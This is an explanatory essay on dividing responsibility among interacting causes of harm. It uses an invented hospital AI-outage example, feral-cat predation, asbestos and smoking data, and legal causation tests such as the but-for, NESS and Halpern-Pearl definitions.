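# Apportioning blame among interacting causes of catastrophe, from extinctions to AI failures

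## One disaster, several causes

Apportioning blame means dividing responsibility for a harm among the people and things that caused it. Epidemiologists do it when a smoker who worked with asbestos develops lung cancer, conservation biologists when a species dies out under several pressures, courts when two defendants injure one claimant, and engineers when a software fault and a poor safeguard together cause an outage. The task is easy when each cause did separate damage, but hard when some of the harm required both causes, because removing either one would have prevented it.

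An invented case, the outage example, has this difficulty in a simple form. A hospital network relies on an AI system and keeps backups for the day the system fails. The backups may be sound or weak. The losses, in any unit the reader likes, are these:

| | Sound backups | Weak backups |
|---|---|---|
| No AI failure | 0 | 0 |
| AI failure | 10 | 100 |

Weak backups do no harm while the AI system works, because nobody needs them. An AI failure causes 10 units of harm if sound backups take over and 100 if weak backups fail to.

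The AI failure is the *trigger*, the event that starts the harm. The weak backups are a *fragility*, a weakness present before the trigger that makes the harm larger or makes it possible. Here it makes the harm larger, because a network with sound backups would still lose 10. If sound backups had kept the loss at 0, the fragility would have made the harm possible.

Causes are *additive* when their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each would have alone. Suppose the AI failure causes a loss of 10 when the backups are sound, and on the same day a burst pipe closes an unrelated clinic, causing a loss of 15. The total loss is 25, of which 15 is due to the pipe. The AI failure and the weak backups are not additive, because the weak backups alone cause no loss, but the two together cause a loss of 100. The *interaction* is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate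 effects, which here is 90.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) sets out the same calculation for the risk of disease. The calculation starts with the risk with both exposures, subtracts the risk with each exposure alone, and adds back the risk with neither, which the two subtractions have removed twice. For the outage example, that gives 100 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 90. The 90 comes from the two causes acting together, and the four numbers provide no basis for dividing it between them.

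The size of an interaction, and even its sign, depends on the scale of measurement. VanderWeele and Knol work through data on lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Subtraction gives a positive interaction of 2.99 percentage points. Division gives a different answer. Both exposures together multiply the baseline risk by 40.9, which is less than the product of the separate multipliers, 8.6 for smoking and 6.1 for asbestos, so on the scale of ratios the interaction is negative. Both calculations are correct. For deciding whom to protect, though, the differences matter more. On these figures, removing asbestos from a smoker's surroundings lowers the risk by 3.55 points and removing it from a non-smoker's lowers it by 0.56, although the ratio is larger for the non-smoker. Money and lives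 add up in the same way, so interaction will mean a departure from addition from here on. (In the outage example the ratios do not even exist, since the loss with neither cause is 0.)

Causes can also interact so that together they do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) cite an example from the epidemiologist Miettinen, in which some drugs can kill by making the blood too acid and others by making it too alkaline, but a careful combination might do no harm. They also point out that interacting causes need not operate at the same time. A person might smoke at 18, work with asbestos at 45, and develop a cancer that needed both. Fragilities, too, often exist long before the trigger arrives, and the people who created them may have left by then.

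### The same structure in an extinction

A hypothetical ground-dwelling mammal can survive on land that cattle and fire have stripped of grass, as long as no new predator arrives. It can also survive the arrival of cats where thick grass hides it. But it dies out where cats arrive on stripped land. The cats' arrival is the trigger and the lost cover is the fragility, and in this case the harm could not happen without the fragility.

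The animal is invented, but biologists have filmed the mechanism in feral cats. For *Feral Cats Are Better Killers in Open Habitats, Revealed by Animal-Borne Video*, McGregor, Legge and colleagues (2015) put collar cameras on 13 feral cats in north-western Australia and recorded 101 hunts in 89 hours of footage. The cats succeeded in 17% of hunts when the prey was in dense grass or among complex rocks, and in 70% when it was in the open. Without cats there are no cat kills in either habitat, so the four numbers, in kills per hundred hunts, are 0, 0, 17 and 70, and the interaction is 53.

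That is an interaction in the number of kills, and McGregor and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the cats reduce prey populations, let alone drive them extinct. Fire and grazing also remove food, so degraded habitat alone would probably reduce the number of surviving animals, whereas the corresponding effect in the outage example is 0.

Threatened species usually face several threats at once. *Impact of multiple small and persistent threats on extinction risk* cites a finding that more than 80% of the species examined on the Red List, the international inventory of extinction risk, face more than one human-caused threat. For birds lost since 1500, *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* singles out the combination of invasive species with habitat loss and degradation as particularly important. In one of its examples, from Hawaii, foraging pigs alter the habitat, which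 allows the spread of invasive mosquitoes that carry avian malaria. One introduced animal thus created the fragility that another exploited. "Trigger" and "fragility" therefore describe roles in a particular harm, and a single species can be involved in both.

### Four questions inside one word

People asked who is to blame for the loss of 100 may answer any of four questions: what caused it, how much difference each cause made, who acted wrongly, and who should pay or change what they do. The answers can be completely different.

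Causation is simple in the outage example. The AI failure and the weak backups both contributed to the loss of 100, and identifying one as a cause does not rule out the other.

The difference each cause made can be measured by how much of the loss would have been prevented without it. Given the weak backups, preventing the AI failure would have prevented a loss of 100. Given the AI failure, sound backups would have prevented 90. These amounts add up to 190 on a loss of 100 because they overlap, so they cannot be treated as shares of the loss. Pearce and Greenland give a similar example of 1,000 people with 35 cases of lung cancer, 21 of which needed both smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would have prevented 30 cases and removing asbestos 25, a total of 55.

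Defendants often argue as if causal contribution were a fixed total, so that more for one party must mean less for another. John Gardner's version of the encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives a good reason to doubt this: if one man hires another to shoot his enemy, the gunman contributes as much to the death as he would have if he had acted for himself. The argument is even weaker when causes interact. An AI vendor who proves that the hospital's backups were weak also proves that the vendor's own failure made a difference of 100, instead of the 10 it would have made with sound backups. The vendor may still have a good case for paying less, but that case can't rest on the size of the difference.

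Wrongdoing depends on conduct, which the four numbers don't measure. The vendor may have released an update without testing it, or it may have taken every precaution that engineers knew of. The hospital may have ignored warnings about its backups for years, or a flood may have damaged them the night before. The losses would be the same in every case. Carelessness can also cause no loss. If a hospital neglects its backups in a year when the AI system never fails, the table shows a loss of 0, but that hospital has behaved no better than an equally careless one that lost 100.

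Liability, or who must pay, is a further question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Causation in the Law*, explains that causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and insurers pay for fires they did not start. Conversely, a householder would probably not have to compensate a burglar who cut himself breaking a window, even if the window caused the cut. The reasons for making someone pay may also concern future effects. The entry mentions Richard Posner's proposal to place responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost. That person might have contributed little to the loss or done nothing ordinarily considered wrong.

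Readers may not be able to tell from a percentage which of these questions it answers. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility for a lung cancer between smoking and asbestos, using nearly the same risk figures as above. Under a rule that treats the two exposures alike, smoking receives 51.77% of the responsibility and asbestos 45.57%. The paper then applies a rule meant for cases where people judge an employer's negligence over asbestos to be worse than smoking, and the share for asbestos rises to between 56% and 58%, although the medical data are the same. A court might have good grounds for using the second rule, but the result does not measure what asbestos did to the patient's lungs.

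### Causes that nobody is to blame for

A cause need not be an agent. The law treats animals, vehicles, fires and collapsing buildings as causes of harm, but the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that modern law holds only persons responsible, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies and states. On that account, an AI system can be a cause of the loss of 100 without being a party to any dispute about it. If anyone has to answer for the loss, it is whoever built, sold or ran the system.

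Conditions that nobody chose can be causes too, though everyday speech tends to leave them out. Hardly anyone mentions oxygen when explaining why a room caught fire. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people look for the abnormal factor and take the rest for granted, so they cite oxygen only when someone was trying to keep it out of the room. Peter Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, takes up their further claim that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact and not of legal policy. Even if that claim is right, how normal a factor is remains a poor guide to how much difference it made. If every hospital in the country had weak backups, investigators might stop mentioning them, but sound backups would still have saved 90.

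A blameless condition can make harm much worse without necessarily reducing what the wrongdoer must pay. An unusually thin skull, for example, may account for the whole difference between a bruise and a death, though its owner has done nothing wrong. Anglo-American courts still hold a defendant liable for harm that would not have occurred without the victim's extremely abnormal condition, provided the condition was already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on *Causation in the Law* quotes the maxim "you take your victim as you find him" for this rule.

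Luo and colleagues blur this point in one place. Their even-handed rule assigns 2.66% of the responsibility to the patient's baseline vulnerability, such as age or genetics, and they describe this share as a proportion that the patient potentially bears. But age and genes are not conduct. If the patient ends up bearing that part of the loss, this is because no rule makes anyone else pay for it, which doesn't show that the patient did anything wrong. Another of their rules raises the background share to 37.38% on the same data, so this mistake could become expensive for a patient.

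Fragilities in hospitals, power grids or public agencies are harder to classify than a thin skull. Some come from bad luck, some from poverty, and some from a decision not to spend money. A hospital that never tested its backups failed to act, and failing to prevent a harm can create legal responsibility if there was a duty to prevent it. The figure of 90 does not establish whether such a duty existed.

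### The order of work

Someone who has to apportion a harm can keep these questions apart by taking them in order:

1. Fix the outcome and the comparison case, meaning the specified alternative to what happened, against which one measures a cause's effect. Explaining why the hospital lost 100 instead of 0 is a different job from explaining why it lost 100 instead of 10.
2. Test whether each candidate cause made a difference to that outcome. Some harms have more causes than they needed, and the obvious test then fails.
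3. Find out whether the causes are additive. If they are, each has a definite share of the harm. If they interact, no single set of shares is correct.
4. Where they interact, choose a rule for dividing the joint effect, give the reason for choosing it, and report how far the answer would move under other defensible rules.
5. Apply the result with the records and rules of the field in question. Extinctions, lawsuits and software or AI failures leave different evidence, and people want the answer for different purposes.
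6. For a disaster that has not happened yet, ask which duties would reduce the expected loss and who should carry them.
7. State which of the four questions the result answers, and what nobody should use it for.

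## Fixing the outcome and the comparison

Two investigators can agree on every fact in the outage example and still disagree about whether the weak backups mattered, because one is explaining why the network had an outage and the other why the outage lasted so long. If the losses are hours of lost service, the AI failure would have stopped the service for 10 hours even with sound backups. The weak backups therefore lengthened the outage by 90 hours but made no difference to whether it happened. The AI failure affected both whether there was an outage and how long it lasted. A hospital manager will prefer to talk about "the outage" and the vendor about "the four-day outage", and both descriptions are accurate.

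Some outcomes occur only past a threshold. Suppose the pharmacy can work from printed records for two days before patients start to miss doses. An outage of 10 hours causes no missed doses and one of 100 hours causes many, so both causes were necessary for the missed doses, even though the weak backups only made the outage longer.

Every species dies out eventually, so a claim about what caused an extinction has to specify a date. Suppose rats wipe out a forest-dependent island bird by 1930, and farmers clear the last of the forest in 1990. The rats affected whether the bird was extinct in 1930, but not whether it is extinct today. Keeping them out would still have given the bird sixty more years, which might have been long enough for somebody to protect the forest.

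The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) makes the same point in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. He uses a medical story to show that a cause of a precise fact need not be a cause of a vaguer fact that follows from it. Billy falls ill, Monday's doctor treats him, and he is well by Tuesday morning. If Monday's doctor had not treated him, Tuesday's doctor would have. Monday's treatment is a cause of Billy's being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday mornings, because without it he would have been sick on Tuesday. It is not a cause of his being alive on Wednesday, because he would have been alive anyway.

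Describing the outcome too precisely creates a different problem. Lipton discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at an intersection. If he had not sped, he would have reached the intersection at another time and missed that lorry, but the speeding did not make a collision of that kind any more likely. Similarly, if the outcome is "an outage that began at 9.14", anyone who delayed the update by a minute made a difference to it. The description should include only the details that matter to the people harmed, such as length and severity.

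### Compared with what?

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in some alternative case. In the outage example, the effect depends on which alternative we choose. The last two rows of this table use new invented figures. Here, a cautious vendor would first try the update at one site that does a twentieth of the network's work, and the staff's older manual process would have lost 40 hours' worth of service over the same days.

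| Comparison case | Loss in that case | Difference from the actual loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system works, backups still weak | 0 | 100 |
| The AI system fails, backups sound | 10 | 90 |
| Same AI system, competently deployed, backups still weak | 5 | 95 |
| No AI system | 40 | 60 |

A board deciding whether to keep the AI system needs to compare it with having no AI system, and over a longer period. If the manual process would have lost another 300 hours' worth of service over the two years in which the AI system ran without trouble, then adopting the system reduced the total loss by 240 hours' worth, even with the outage included. The deployment could still have been careless and added 95 hours' worth to the loss. A vendor who answers a complaint about the deployment by describing the system's benefits has switched to a different comparison.

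"Competently deployed" also needs a definition. A careful vendor might have refused to install the update anywhere until the hospital's backups passed a test. In that comparison case, the trial site has sound backups and loses half an hour, so the difference rises to 99.5 hours. All of it looks like the effect of poor deployment, although part of it comes from the hospital's weak backups.

For extinctions, the comparison is often either with no invader or with the same invader in intact habitat. The cats account for all the kills that McGregor and colleagues recorded in the open if the comparison is with no cats, but the open ground accounts for 53 of every 70 of those kills if the comparison is with the same cats hunting in thick cover.

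People often leave the comparison unspoken, which makes some disagreements look deeper than they are. Hart and Honoré describe a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and an international food authority blames on the government's failure to store grain. Hart and Honoré thought the two differed about what was normal. Lipton better explains the difference by saying that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it came to India and not to countries that had them. Each answer would hold even if droughts and empty granaries were both common.

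Whether a trigger or a fragility explains the outcome also depends on the comparison. The AI failure explains why the hospital lost service this week rather than last week, while the weak backups explain why it lost 100 hours when another hospital with the same AI failure lost 10. An investigator who only compares one hospital before and after the event will tend to find the trigger, because the fragility was there all along, while one who only compares hospitals hit by the same failure will tend to find the fragility.

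### What would have happened anyway?

A *replacement cause* is one that would have produced a similar harm if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose the AI failure happens in October, and criminals already inside the network are going to disable the AI system in November. Each event would make the hospital lose 100 hours with weak backups or 10 with sound ones. The hospital repairs its weak backups after the October failure, so it loses only 10 hours in November and 110 in total. Without the October failure, nobody would have repaired the backups, and the hospital would have lost 100 hours in November. The AI failure therefore added only 10 hours to the two-month total. With sound backups from the start, the total would have been 20 hours, so the weak backups added 90.

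The result depends on the repair. If the hospital had learned nothing from October, the attack would have added another 100, and preventing the AI failure would have reduced the total from 200 to 100. Unlike an outage, the extinction of a species can happen only once, so removing one cause may only delay it. If foxes were going to reach the stripped land ten years after the cats and eat the last of the mammals, keeping the cats out would have delayed the extinction by ten years. Restoring the grass could have saved the species from both predators, if grass hides the animals from foxes as well as it does from cats.

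A fragility can also have replacements. In a case Lipton takes from Hart and Honoré, someone carelessly leaves a lift shaft open, and a lad posing as the lift operator invites a man to step into it. Lipton would count the open shaft as a cause of the injury if the lad was only seizing an opportunity, but not if the lad was determined to do harm and would almost certainly have found another way. Similarly, whether weak backups mattered to a deliberate attack may depend on what else the attacker could have used.

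A replacement cause affects how much difference the actual cause made, but it is not the cause of what happened. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's throw is the cause because her rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. To defend such a claim, an investigator needs a fact that would have been different if the other candidate had done the damage, such as the side on which a bullet entered.

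Anyone responsible for a trigger has a reason to claim that something else would have gone wrong sooner or later, and the claim is easy to make. It is useful only with a specific replacement and estimates of that replacement's date and probability. If the November attack had only a 50% chance of happening, the expected total would be 105 with the October failure and 50 without it, so the failure would make an expected difference of 55 instead of 10.

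### Causes and background conditions

Any harm has far more necessary conditions than an investigator can list. John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for calling one of them the cause and the others mere conditions. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), he considers a person who eats a dish and dies. People call the dish the cause, but the death may also have required a particular constitution, state of health and perhaps even state of the atmosphere. Mill concludes that "the real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents", and complains of the "capricious manner" in which people choose one.

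Mill also explains why people tend to choose the dish. Eating it was an event, whereas the person's constitution was a state that could have lasted for years without doing harm. The event completed the set of conditions, and the effect followed at once. A trigger and a fragility are related in the same way, and on Mill's view the trigger is no more closely related to the harm than the fragility is.

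Absences are more awkward for Mill. When people say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, Mill replies that the sentinel's absence only failed to prevent the surprise, since it did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. He still includes such negative conditions in the full cause, so the failure to run a backup test would belong there too. An investigator can leave open whether an absence really produces anything, because sound backups would have saved 90 hours either way.

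Hart and Honoré thought that the choice follows principles. Besides abnormal conditions, they gave a special place to free, deliberate and informed human acts. In one example, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, B deliberately pours petrol on the flames just as they are dying, and the forest burns down. They hold that B's act is the cause and A's is not, but that A's would have remained the cause if a light breeze had revived the flames. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) reports that when the psychologist McClure and his colleagues tested these intuitions, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that did. So Hart and Honoré described a real habit of thought, but it can mislead someone measuring how much difference each act made, because the forest would not have burned without A's cigarette either.

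Lipton raises two further difficulties. First, many causes are normal events, as when an old person dies of pneumonia, which kills many old people. Second, ordinary judgment depends on timing. If a falling tree badly injures a man and a careless driver then runs him over, people say the driver killed him, even if he would have survived the car without the earlier injury. If the tree hits him afterwards, on the way to hospital, they call it a coincidence and say the driver did not kill him. Lipton attributes this to people taking everything before the driver's act as given and ignoring unusual events after it, unless the person acting foresaw them. Judging this way, people would hold the AI failure responsible for the full 100 hours if a flood had ruined the backups the night before, but perhaps not if the flood came an hour after the failure, even though the four numbers would be the same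 in both cases.

Halpern's formal model lists the relevant variables, gives equations for how they affect one another, and ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Under his rule, something counts as a cause only if changing it would change the outcome in an alternative situation at least as normal as what actually happened. The rule helps with omissions. In one version of Billy's story, his doctor forgets to treat him, and 99 other doctors in the hospital don't treat him either. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not other doctors' patients, so the situation in which Billy's doctor treats him is more normal than what happened, and the situation in which another doctor treats him is less normal. Only his own doctor's omission therefore counts as a cause of his still being sick.

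### Neglected maintenance

Long-neglected maintenance is a hard case for all these accounts because it can be both common and a breach of duty. Suppose most hospitals don't test their backups, although a regulation requires monthly tests. If "normal" means usual, a hospital with sound backups is less normal than the one that had the outage, so Halpern's rule excludes the comparison and the weak backups become part of the background. If "normal" means complying with the regulation, the rule allows the comparison and the weak backups are a cause. The equations and the 90 hours are the same under both rankings.

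Halpern lets frequency, morality and convention all contribute to normality, and notes that the law supplies its own standards. A seat belt that breaks in a crash could count as a cause of death if it fell below the legal standard, but if it met the standard, people would blame the circumstances of the crash. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), which he wrote with Christopher Hitchcock, presents this flexibility as an advantage, since it explains how people who agree about the structure of a case can still disagree about its causes. Halpern also admits the danger that a modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking.

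Experiments suggest that most people would count the neglect as a cause. Summers describes one by Knobe and Fraser in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants rated each person's causal role from −3 to +3, giving the professor an average of 2.2 and the assistant −1.2. Both had done something usual, but only the professor had broken a rule. In other studies Summers cites, people treated an omission as a cause when it violated a norm and not otherwise.

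Psychologists disagree about why. Some think breaking a rule makes it easier to imagine the alternative in which nobody broke it. Others, including Mark Alicke, think people blame the professor first and call him the cause because they blame him. Summers thinks it is too early to decide. If Alicke is right, an investigator argues in a circle by calling neglect the main cause and then using that finding to show who is to blame.

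Keeping the duty separate from the measurement is safer. An investigator can treat maintenance as a variable whenever changing it would have changed the outcome, report the difference, and then say whether anyone had a duty to do the work. This also suits extinctions, where decades of lawful grazing may have stripped the land of plant cover and there is no rule by which to call the loss abnormal.

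### What an attribution must state

- The outcome, with its place, date and unit, and any threshold that makes it count as a disaster.
- The comparison case for each cause, including what changes and what stays as it was.
- The period over which losses count.
- Any replacement cause, with its likely date and the evidence for it.
- The conditions treated as background, and whether the reason for leaving them out was that they were usual, that they were lawful, or that nobody could have changed them.

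For the outage example, an adequate statement would be: "In October, the network lost 100 more hours of service than it would have lost with the same weak backups but no AI failure. With sound backups, the same failure would have led to 10 more lost hours. These figures exclude the attack expected in November."

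## Testing whether each cause made a difference

After settling the outcome and the comparison case, an investigator can test the candidate causes one at a time, usually starting with the *but-for test*. The investigator replaces the candidate with its comparison case, leaves everything else as it was, and works out whether the harm would still have happened. If it would not, the candidate passes. In the outage example, the loss of 100 would not have happened if the AI had not failed, or if the backups had been sound, so the AI failure and the weak backups both pass.

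The UK Supreme Court, in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), discusses two older insurance cases with this structure. In *Wayne Tank*, an employee left untested, defective equipment running unattended overnight, and the factory burned down. The fire would not have happened if the equipment had been switched off or had been sound. In *The Miss Jay Jay*, a badly designed yacht sank in rough seas, and neither the design nor the sea would have sunk it alone. Each case has a trigger and a fragility, and all four causes pass the but-for test. The yacht's insurers had to pay because the policy covered the sea conditions and did not exclude the design defects. The insurers in *Wayne Tank* did not have to pay because the policy excluded one of the two causes. The causal test gave the same result in both cases, so who paid depended on the contracts.

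Passing the test proves little by itself, since the countless background conditions of any harm pass it too. The court considered these false positives the test's main inadequacy. It said they are why people often describe the test as a minimum threshold, and that this description is correct for most purposes. The description doesn't always hold, though, because some real causes fail the test.

### Harms with more causes than they needed

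Suppose two suppliers send faulty updates to the AI system at the same moment, and either update alone is enough to make it fail. The system would still have failed if only one supplier had sent its update, so neither update passes the but-for test. Yet the system would have kept running if neither update had been sent. This is *overdetermination*: there are more causes than are needed to produce the harm, so removing any one of them would not prevent it.

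In the standard legal example, two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. American courts dealt with such fires in the 1920s. The Supreme Court adds the example of two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same instant, when either bullet alone would have killed him. If failing the but-for test ruled out a cause, neither shot would count as a cause of the hiker's death.

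Overdetermination differs from the earlier case of Suzy and Billy because both fires reached the house, whereas Billy's rock would have broken the bottle but never touched it. An investigator who treats the second fire as only a replacement cause misdescribes what happened.

One solution is to test the two fires as a group, since removing both would have saved the house. However, a group made up of the two fires and a passing cyclist would also meet this test, so the test needs some way to exclude the cyclist from the group.

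### Twenty people and a bus

The Supreme Court dispute concerned a harm with very many causes. In March 2020, the UK government imposed Covid-19 restrictions that interrupted businesses across the country. Many of them had insurance against losses that followed a case of a notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, often 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought a test case against eight insurers on behalf of policyholders.

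The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of a given business, so the local cases had made no difference and could not have caused the loss. The judges accepted that the government probably would have acted the same way. But about 20 circles with a 25-mile radius, each covering almost 2,000 square miles, would cover more or less the whole of England. Anyone who applied the but-for test to each circle in turn would probably conclude that no circle's cases caused the restrictions, even though the government was responding to the cases in all of them.

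The judges compared this with an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary and, unlike either of the two fires, none was sufficient on its own. The but-for test therefore implies that nobody's actions destroyed the bus, a conclusion the court called absurd. The same difficulty arises when a board votes unanimously to sell a dangerous product although a majority would have been enough, or when many firms pollute one river.

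Insurance law also had precedents. In a New Zealand case, an insured company director and an uninsured person shared lawyers. Some of the costs would have arisen even if nobody had sued the director, but he could still recover them.

Does the reasoning hold for 200,000 causes, or for a teaspoon of water added to a flood? Richard Wright, another legal scholar, argues that the teaspoon did contribute. If a million people had each added one, denying that any of them contributed would leave the flood without a cause. He thinks people hesitate to call the teaspoon a cause because they are really judging responsibility. The court disagreed with him insofar as he treats causation as purely a question of fact. In its view, whether one event among very many counts as a cause depends on the context, and in an insurance claim all that matters is which risks the insurer agreed to cover.

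The judges therefore turned to the contracts. Both sides could have foreseen that a serious outbreak would not stay inside a 25-mile circle, and the policies did not exclude losses that cases outside it had also caused. Each case of Covid-19 was an equally effective cause of the restrictions, so a single case inside the circle before the government acted was enough to establish causation. The insurers also argued, as a fallback, that a court should weigh all the local cases against all the others. The judges replied that nobody could divide a business's loss between cases of disease, and that the policies provided no basis for choosing a threshold of 50%, 40% or 30%.

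The ruling settles what those policies meant, but part of its reasoning applies to other disputes. The judges found "nothing in principle or in the concept of causation" to stop an event from being a cause when it was neither necessary nor sufficient, and most of their examples came from outside insurance. On that reasoning, a software supplier whose fault was one of twenty could not rule it out as a cause just by showing that the other nineteen would have been enough. The judges still agreed with the insurers that in the vast majority of cases, in any field of law or ordinary life, an event that fails the but-for test is not a cause. Nor does the ruling establish that everyone who contributes a little to a harm is liable for negligence. The judges said there is no general answer to whether such a contribution counts as a cause, and they set aside fault, which a negligence claim requires.

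### The NESS test

Wright's own test, NESS, handles the bus case without appealing to contracts. The name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The investigator looks for a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, then removes the candidate cause. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the candidate is a cause.

Suppose it takes 13 people to move the bus, and Anna is one of the 20 who pushed. Anna and any 12 of the others are a sufficient set. Without her, the remaining 12 could not have moved the bus, so she is a cause. The same is true of each of the other 19, but not of a man who rested his hand on the bus without pushing, because any set that is sufficient with him is also sufficient without him.

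Each of the two fires is sufficient by itself, given the ordinary background conditions, so both are causes under NESS. In the outage example, the AI failure and the weak backups are sufficient for the loss of 100 only together, so NESS and the but-for test agree. The two tests differ in how they treat sufficient sets that do not include the candidate. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) explains Wright's distinction between strong necessity, which the but-for test requires, and weak necessity. A candidate is weakly necessary if at least one sufficient set needed it, regardless of what other sufficient sets there were.

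"Sufficient" is hard to define. In Halpern's example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. Yet the poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set for her death, and without the poison, drinking the tea would not have been sufficient. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the set is sufficient without that condition, since she dies whether or not she is alive at that moment. He also wonders where the additions would stop, because someone could also require that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

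Wright later distinguished between conditions from which one can deduce the harm and conditions that produce it through a causal law. Beckers turns this distinction into a procedure that represents the laws as equations and requires an unbroken chain of causes from the candidate to the harm, with each link passing the NESS test. The chain from the poisoning would have to include the poison taking effect, which never happened, so the poisoning is not a cause.

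Halpern had already proposed a repaired version of the test in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), but Beckers argues that it isn't faithful to Wright. In one of his examples, a trainee assassin loses his nerve, and his supervisor, who is there as backup, shoots the victim instead. Under Halpern's version, her shot is not a cause of the death, even though the victim would have lived without it.

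### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed an investigator to apply it in altered circumstances. Their definition, in the form they published in 2005, amounts to five steps:

1. Build a model of variables and equations, as in Halpern's treatment of normality, and list the values each variable can take.
2. Check that the candidate and the harm both actually occurred.
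3. Look for a change to the other variables that would make the harm depend on the candidate.
4. Check that the change has not invented the connection. With the candidate present, the harm must still occur after all or any part of the change. It must also still occur when any variables on the path from the candidate to the harm take the values they actually had.
5. Remove anything from the candidate that the result does not need.

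Halpern's example is a forest fire that either a dropped match or a lightning strike would have started alone. The test for the lightning removes the match. Without the match, the fire starts if lightning strikes and doesn't start otherwise, so the lightning is a cause. The same argument applies to the match. For the bus, removing seven of the other people leaves thirteen, including Anna, and the bus then stays on the cliff if she stops pushing. Halpern also uses the number of changes to calculate a "degree of responsibility", which a later section compares with other rules for dividing a harm. The last step removes the cyclist from the group of fires.

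The fourth step deals with potential causes that arrive too late. Suppose faulty update A stops the AI system at 9.00, and faulty update B arrives at 9.05, after the system has stopped. Without update A, the failure would depend on update B. But update B did not stop a running system, and if we hold that fact fixed, sending update B makes no difference to the failure. Update A is therefore a cause and update B is not. To get this result, the model needs a variable for whether update B stopped a running system. If it included only which updates the suppliers sent, nothing would distinguish the two, and both would count as causes.

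Allowing imaginary changes when testing a cause has odd results. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2 for candidate B. Only the 17 who voted for A are causes of the victory. But if the ballot also includes a candidate C, for whom nobody votes, the two B voters become causes too. This is because the test can imagine eight of A's voters switching to C, which makes the result 9–2–8. If a B voter then also moved to C, A and C would tie, so in the imagined election A's win depends on that voter choosing B.

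Halpern's 2015 version lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. The B voters then no longer count as causes. Neither fire is a cause by itself any longer, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". Any eight of the people pushing the bus are together a cause, because the bus would not have moved if those eight had stopped, and each person is part of several such groups. Halpern considers it an advantage that this version separates harms that needed both causes from harms that needed only one. In the outage example, the AI failure and the weak backups are each still a full cause.

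### Where the tests disagree

The results below use Beckers's procedure for the NESS test. The last three cases need some explanation.

| Candidate cause | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak backups in the outage example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One of two fires, either sufficient | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause |
| One of 20 people pushing, 13 needed | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause |
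| Update B, arriving after update A | No | No | No | No |
| Weak backups during electrical repairs | No | No | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Switching on a system that fills the disk | No | Yes | No | No |
| 13 units of effluent alongside 15, with 14 needed | No | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | No |

The case of the electrical repairs fits a set of equations that Beckers uses to separate NESS from the 2005 definition. A hospital with weak backups plans repairs that will stop its service for four days. It will cancel them if the AI system fails, but the system works, so the repairs go ahead and the service stops. Nobody needed the backups that week. The 2005 definition still counts the weak backups as a cause of the four-day outage, because if the AI system had failed, the hospital would have cancelled the repairs, and whether there was a long outage would have depended on the backups.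 NESS gives the better answer here. It does not count the weak backups as a cause, because the repairs were sufficient for the outage and the weak backups were not a necessary element of any sufficient set of conditions that actually held.

The 2005 definition can also give credit to a safeguard that nobody needed. In an example Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, while under the 2015 version it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Investigators who used the 2005 definition could credit working backups with keeping a hospital open on a day when the AI system never failed.

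The tests give the opposite results in the disk case. Hospital staff switch on an AI system, its logs fill a disk, and the full disk stops the service. The service would also have stopped if they had left the system off. On Beckers's account of NESS, switching on the system caused the stoppage because it filled the disk, which stopped the service. Neither Halpern-Pearl version counts it as a cause, because the service stops whenever the system is off, whatever happens to the disk. NESS describes how the stoppage came about. The other tests are more useful for measuring how much difference the staff made, because the service would have stopped either way.

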